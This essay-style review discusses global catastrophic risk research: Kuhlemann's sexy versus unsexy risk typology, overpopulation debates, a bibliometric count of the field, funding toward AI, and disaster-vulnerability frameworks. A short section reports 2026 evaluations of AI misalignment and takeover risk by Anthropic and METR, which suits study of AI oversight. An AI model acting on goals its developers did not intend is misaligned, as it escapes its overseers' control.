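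Philip Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, defines overpopulation without relying on a single index. He says the world is overpopulated if people are degrading essential ecosystem services in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations, or displacing wild species so thoroughly that they threaten a mass extinction. An unprecedentedly large population must also be part of the cause, and a smaller one must make avoiding the harm significantly more likely. The journal that published the article receives funding from Population Matters, a charity where Kuhlemann was a trustee, but is editorially independent.

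Cafaro concludes that the world is overpopulated on both counts. On climate, he cites the UN's climate panel, which names population growth and rising income per person as the strongest drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. On wildlife, he notes that at least 680 vertebrate species have gone extinct since 1500 and that about a quarter of the species conservationists have assessed are threatened. Mass extinction would be a terrible loss, but it counts as a global catastrophe in the usual sense only if it also greatly harms people.

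The definition is also easy to satisfy. If it referred to consumption per person instead of population, the same evidence would show that the world overconsumes. Cafaro would probably accept this, since he wants to reduce both. He emphasises population for political reasons. Over the past century nearly every country has become richer, while fertility has fallen nearly everywhere, so he thinks birth rates are easier to change than consumption. He may well be right, but if people choose smaller families this readily, population is also the part of the problem that needs the least extra attention.

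### The main objections

Many environmentalists reply that the problem is the number of rich people rather than the total population. Stanbury (2024), in *Population, Climate Change and the Philosopher's Message*, describes a calculation by Lianos and Pseiridis that the Earth can sustain 3.1 billion people who each consume $9,000 worth of resources a year. The average American consumes about $90,000 worth. The same total consumption would support 8.2 billion people at $3,400 each, or 310 million at the American level, fewer than live in the United States. Cafaro answers that people in poor countries will consume more and deserve to. Kuhlemann adds that poverty can also harm the environment, since people without other work often turn to overfishing, hunting and cutting wood for fuel.

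These are good reasons to expect population to matter in the long run, but they are weaker for climate change, where time is short. In the Cambridge lecture *Overpopulation*, Greaves (2017) argued that the simple inference from more people to more climate change is flawed once one understands the physics. Warming depends roughly on all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. If countries reach net zero by 2050, people born later will add little to that total, and a fall in birth rates starting now would barely change the population's size by 2050. In an editorial in the same issue of *The Journal of Population and Sustainability* as Cafaro's article, David Samways replies that a long delay is a reason to start earlier. That is a fair point about soil and wildlife, which will still be under pressure in 2100.

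Overpopulation also has a record of failed predictions. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. New crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation averted the disaster. Kuhlemann, who takes her definition of overpopulation from a later book by Ehrlich and his wife Anne, replies that these methods use up soil and water. She expects erosion and warming to cut farm productivity by about 20 per cent by 2050, while the population grows by two billion. To keep food per person constant, farmers would then need improvements worth about 58 per cent over 32 years, or 1.4 per cent a year. World cereal yields have risen faster than that on average since the 1960s. Her figures are a reason to worry about agriculture, but they don't show that famine is likely.

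The history of population control is a more serious difficulty for her proposals. Under China's one-child policy, about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a global average of 107. According to Stanbury, coercive sterilisation programmes were targeting lower-caste women in India, women prisoners in California, and women with HIV in Africa and Latin America as recently as 2014. Stanbury accepts that the world is overpopulated, but argues that the one-child message of Kuhlemann and other philosophers would burden women most, particularly poor women and women of colour. *On the Human Right to Found a Family* rejects limits on family size altogether and defends a right to have several children.

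Kuhlemann's articles rely on persuasion and contraception rather than force. A bad remedy wouldn't show that she is wrong about the problem, but it does affect how much priority the problem should get. Stanbury cites an estimate that if everyone kept to one child by 2045, the population would fall to about 3.45 billion by 2100. No acceptable policy is likely to achieve anything close to that, so the realistic benefits of working on population are much smaller than the size of the problem suggests.

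Kuhlemann is least convincing on population decline. She calls the fear of it "primal and tribal", a relic of times when survival depended on how many young men a group could send to war. But people who worry about decline today mostly worry about who will pay for pensions and care. If everyone had one child, four grandparents would share a single grandchild. Kuhlemann objects that population growth endangers public finances, but so does rapid ageing. A better reply would have been that growth has to end at some point, and every society that ends it will grow older for a while. Even that wouldn't settle how fast the change should be, and a one-child norm would make it very fast.

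### If the example fails

Someone can reject Kuhlemann's argument about overpopulation and still accept her distinction between sexy and unsexy risks. She sets out the typology before she turns to overpopulation, and climate change and soil loss fit it without any claim about how many people there should be. If the real problems are emissions, erosion and empty aquifers rather than overpopulation, they are just as slow and messy. Kuhlemann would probably object that describing the problems this way is the relabelling she complained about in her 2018 talk.

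Her explanation of neglect would be weakened more. If overpopulation is not a global catastrophic risk in its own right, researchers were correct to leave it off their lists, even if they did so out of bias or conceit. People can neglect a danger because it is dull or because it is small. Anyone who wants soil loss to get more attention, for example, would have to estimate how many people it is likely to harm, and knowing that few researchers find it exciting would not help them make that estimate.

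## Whether the neglect is real, and how other critics argue

Kuhlemann's account of why people neglect slow catastrophes assumes that they do. She could mean that specialists in catastrophic risk overlook these dangers, or that people in general do. The evidence about specialists is mixed. The claim about people in general is hard to defend for climate change, though easier for some other slow harms.

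### What the specialists write about

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of the field's literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and got 3,437 results. They then linked documents that cite the same works, giving less weight to works cited often in the collection so that a few famous books wouldn't make the whole field look alike. For example, a book that 200 documents cite adds 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a report that four documents cite adds 1/4.

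Software sorted the linked documents into clusters. The nine authors then removed clusters in which "existential risk" meant something unrelated, such as the danger an illness poses to one person. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: AI, climate change, pandemics, biotechnology, food security, governance, risk management, reasoning about risk, transhumanism (the use of science to overcome human limits), and the field's foundations.

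The field is small but has grown from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, with climate change a close second. The table compares these results with Kuhlemann's three features.

| Risk | Type, by the three features | Place in the literature | Fits Kuhlemann's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Sexy | Largest topic | Yes |
| Pandemics | Mostly sexy | Own cluster | Yes |
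| Nuclear war | Mostly sexy | No cluster, few papers | No |
| Asteroids and comets | Sexy | Almost absent | No |
| Climate change | Mostly unsexy | Close second to AI | No |
| Ecosystem collapse | Unsexy | No cluster, few papers | Yes |
| Overpopulation | Unsexy | No cluster | Yes |

Four out of seven is hardly better than tossing a coin, though seven cases are too few to prove much. The last row also supports Kuhlemann only if overpopulation belongs on the list. Population growth barely comes up in the review's account of the ten clusters. It appears in the description of a paper by Karim Jebari, who worries that longer human lifespans would add to environmental stress.

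The asteroid result is the most awkward for Kuhlemann. Jehn and colleagues suggest that specialists write little about asteroids because research has shown that a large impact is unlikely soon, and its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. If so, researchers lost interest in one of the most cinematic dangers because of the evidence.

The reviewers have another explanation for the pattern, which is how old each topic is. People had studied nuclear war and ecological decline for decades before anyone coined the term "global catastrophic risk", and those researchers never needed the term. AI risk developed alongside the field and shares its vocabulary. Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing existential risk mentioned AI only in passing, but much of the early work that followed gave it major attention. Age explains the scarcity of papers on nuclear war and ecosystems without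 appealing to vanity or bias, but it doesn't explain why climate change, which is also older than the field, still comes second.

The food security cluster supports Kuhlemann better. Its papers deal mostly with volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars that block sunlight, and with the sudden loss of electricity grids. The dangers the review describes there don't include slow soil erosion or falling water tables, which also threaten harvests. These sudden and slow threats do roughly the same harm and differ mainly in speed, so comparing them is a fairer test than comparing asteroids with overpopulation. But one paper in the climate cluster identifies food insecurity as the most worrying route from warming to global catastrophe, so the field doesn't entirely ignore slow threats to food.

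### What the count leaves out

The review's climate cluster makes up a quarter of 150 documents a year, or fewer than 40. Climate scientists publish tens of thousands of papers annually, but nearly all of them fall outside the sample because they don't use the terms of catastrophe research. The cluster mostly represents catastrophe researchers thinking about the climate, so it is weak evidence of how much attention climate scientists pay to catastrophe. Even Florian Jehn's own study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war is missing because it doesn't use the right phrase.

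The same method also misses much of the work on AI. Many technical researchers publish on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and an earlier study found that only a small fraction of their output reached conventional academic outlets. The gap between the community's work on AI and its work on ecosystem collapse is therefore probably wider than it appears in journals.

Outside that community, the ranking is very different. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library for threats to humanity's existence and found that 69 per cent of the mentions concerned nuclear war. For its 2026 risk report, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 900 experts from business, government, universities and civil society. Their top five risks, according to a comparison of risk reports by the World Academy of Art and Science, were geoeconomic confrontation, misinformation, social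 polarisation, extreme weather and state-based armed conflict. Most of these are messy problems driven by behaviour, and none is a hostile AI takeover.

At least one organisation concerned with global catastrophe does discuss human behaviour. In a chapter on climate change, the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) lists lifestyles, consumption and unequal use of resources among the causes, and points out that wealthier populations have far higher footprints per person. Kuhlemann's complaint therefore applies most strongly to one research community and its donors.

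### Where the money goes

Those donors do favour AI. Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database. By December 2021 this large funder, set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and a little over $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks in general. AI received 59 per cent of the total, and AI and pandemics together received 89 per cent. Not all of the AI money went to existential risk, and this was only one funder, but the proportions are what Kuhlemann would predict.

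However, foundations and individuals worldwide give several billion dollars a year to fight climate change. Even without government spending, one year of that giving is many times Open Philanthropy's AI total. A donor who ignores climate change may think others already fund that work adequately.

Funding for catastrophe research outside AI seems to have become even scarcer since 2021. Florian Jehn posted a summary of the review online as FJehn (2025), under the same title, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, and commented that the paper now felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". Jehn wrote that much of the money for catastrophic risk goes to AI, leaving existing organisations with nothing. ALLFED, the food group that Kuhlemann advised, was cutting much of its programme and appealing for $800,000. Jehn has written several papers with ALLFED's co-founder David Denkenberger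 and is hardly neutral, but a public appeal for emergency funds is good evidence of financial trouble.

ALLFED works on sudden disasters, so it should have done well if its donors were following Kuhlemann's three features. Its difficulties suggest that donors moved their money to AI from all other risks, including other sexy ones, because they thought advanced AI was close. FJehn also thinks this was their reason, but argues that it would be bad if AI risk had not materialised within five years and most of the other organisations had closed by then.

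Competition for attention may work differently from competition for money. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, testing whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risk, about present problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

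That counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each new fear pushes out an old one. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask about soil, climate or population. Someone who has read a headline can also easily worry about two things at once, whereas a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two projects and a doctoral student can't write two dissertations.

### When unequal attention is a mistake

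Even a clear imbalance wouldn't show that anyone had made a mistake. What an extra dollar achieves depends on the size of the danger, how much people can do about it, and how much others already spend. Suppose a risk has an expected toll of H lives and current spending of S dollars, and doubling that spending would remove a fraction f of the risk. An extra dollar would then save very roughly H × f ÷ S lives.

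In an invented example, a slow disaster has an expected toll of 100 million lives. The world already spends $10 billion on it, and doubling that spending would remove 2 per cent of the risk, saving two million lives at $5,000 each. A sudden disaster has an expected toll of only 10 million lives, but the world spends $200 million on it, and doubling that would remove 5 per cent of the risk, saving 500,000 lives at $400 each. Although the sudden disaster is a tenth the size, a donor should still prefer to fund work on it, because each extra dollar would save 12.5 times as many lives.

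In this example, the slow disaster would be the better choice if fascination with the sudden one had led people to overestimate its probability by a factor of more than 12.5. Errors of that size are possible. In the discussion under Jehn's summary, the forum member Vasco Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and contrasted this with a figure of 5 in a million that Grilo attributed to Ord. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 800,000. Grilo also asked whether Jehn had found detailed estimates, while working on the review, of how likely the world's population was to fall by a given fraction. Jehn had seen none.

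Published estimates are often poorly supported. Cooke cites a survey by S. J. Beard and colleagues of methods for estimating existential risk, which found that the least rigorous methods were also the most popular. Almost every estimate in the popular press comes from a single person, with little explanation of how that person reached it. This weakness is more specific than a taste for films, and more useful to Kuhlemann, because a bad estimate enters the calculation directly. It could also affect slow risks, since nobody has a well-tested probability for ecosystem collapse either.

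Existing effort can also be a misleading measure of neglect. Money spent on ordinary climate policy makes extreme warming less likely, so it counts towards preventing catastrophe even if the people spending it never think about the worst case. Money spent on managing a national park may do much less to prevent a global ecological collapse. The reviewers call ecosystem breakdown "surprisingly under-researched" from a catastrophic risk perspective, given its possible scale and likelihood, and it seems more likely than climate change to be truly neglected. They ask for more research on other subjects without asking for less on AI. This request is sensible, but it doesn't help a funder with a fixed budget decide what to cut.

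### AI risk since 2019

When Kuhlemann's paper came out, researchers could only reason about hostile AI in the abstract, whereas companies now assess their own systems and outsiders check the results. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI acting on goals its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought the company's evidence was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic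 could have vetoed it, though it redacted nothing. About two weeks later, with much wider access, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A takeover is still hypothetical, but if limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will grow as the models improve, which is a reason for concern regardless of how exciting the subject is.

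### Boring apocalypses

Several other critics think existential risk researchers look for danger in the wrong places, and some use better tools than Kuhlemann's two categories. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas divide every catastrophe into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, much as disaster researchers do. In Cooke's example of a shooting, the bullet is the hazard, standing in front of it is the exposure, and the body's dependence on blood and working organs is the vulnerability.

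Kuhlemann sorts dangers into sexy and unsexy ones and asks researchers to pay more attention to the unsexy ones. Liu, Lauta and Maas find dull elements in every danger, so an asteroid specialist who accepts their argument can start work on food reserves or weak governments without giving up asteroids. Their list of vulnerabilities also includes growing social and economic sameness around the world, which could leave every country open to the same shock. This sameness develops slowly, crosses disciplines and comes from human behaviour, yet it might matter most in a disaster that takes only a week.

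Disaster researchers use the "pressure and release" model to explain how slow processes lead to sudden disasters. As Cooke explains it, root causes such as economic systems and ideologies create more immediate pressures, which in turn create unsafe conditions. Suppose high land prices drive poor families to the edge of a city, the city grows faster than its inspectors can work, and thousands of people end up in badly built houses. An earthquake then kills them in under a minute. It would make little sense to classify that disaster as either sexy or unsexy, because the deaths were sudden but the conditions that caused them developed slowly.

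This approach seems more useful to me than Kuhlemann's because it identifies where people could intervene. But almost anything can be a vulnerability, so its users, like everyone else, still have to decide what to fix first.

### A disagreement about values

Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of choosing arbitrary categories of risk, but they put more of the blame on its philosophy. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what people do now. On this approach, the catastrophe to avoid is any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest possible level of productivity and control over nature.

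That definition has the strange result that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe, in the same broad class as extinction in a nuclear war, if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress. Kuhlemann wants to avert catastrophe through a smaller population with more modest habits, but if that population also stopped developing new technology for good, the definition would count the outcome as an existential catastrophe too.

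Cremer and Kemp's diagnosis could be right even if Kuhlemann's is wrong, because a researcher with no cognitive biases would still rank risks unusually if they wanted an unusual future. To show how few people share these values, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. The review's data on authors fit their worry that the field is narrow: about 75 per cent are men, around 60 per cent of publications come from the United States and Britain, and none of the ten most prolific researchers is a woman.

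Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view can still be correct, but argue that relying on a single unrepresentative view is risky when so much is uncertain. They propose giving the public more say in decisions about catastrophic risk. This would probably make the field's priorities more legitimate, but its benefit to unsexy risks is doubtful, since by Kuhlemann's account most people share the biases that cause these risks to be neglected.

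Cremer and Kemp also point to the influence of Bostrom's framework. By May 2021 his 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while *Governing Boring Apocalypses* had 24. The comparison favours Bostrom because his papers had had much longer to collect citations. Cremer and Kemp mention few attempts at an alternative framework, naming *Governing Boring Apocalypses* and a classification by Shahar Avin and colleagues but not Kuhlemann's typology.

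### How researchers have used Kuhlemann's paper

Those who do cite Kuhlemann take different points from her work. Jehn and colleagues mention her in one sentence, as someone who traces many catastrophes back to overpopulation. Cooke concludes by warning forecasters that risk evaluations may be biased towards sexy dangers, but does not mention overpopulation in that warning.

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) lists Kuhlemann among researchers who compare catastrophes that don't quickly cause extinction. Baum, who also wrote the paper on humanity's long-term trajectories with her, wants to correct a popular argument that leads many researchers to conclude that natural risks hardly matter. The argument uses one simple estimate of the yearly probability of something that has not happened in n years, which is 1 ÷ 3n. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, so the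 estimated chance of natural extinction is roughly 2 in a million per year. Nuclear weapons had existed for only 77 years when Baum wrote, so the same formula gives about 4 in a thousand.

Baum replies that the long record covers people who lived very differently from us. Stone Age hunters could survive a solar storm without noticing it, but a society that depends on electricity might not cope as well. The record also covers only extinction, and a collapse of civilisation could be nearly as bad in the long run if the survivors never rebuilt. Baum gives collapse a weight by dividing its long-term loss by that of extinction. If the weight were 0.1, a collapse ten times as likely as extinction would deserve equal concern.

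This argument is probably the most useful response to the question Kuhlemann raised, because it identifies what she would need to show. Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very likely recover, which puts the weight given to collapse near zero and makes extinction far more important. Baum, Kuhlemann and their co-authors were less optimistic about recovery in 2019. Baum says that researchers have done little analysis of this and doesn't settle on a value. The argument also strengthens the case for attention to asteroids and volcanoes as much as to slow disasters, because a sudden shock can bring down a civilisation too.
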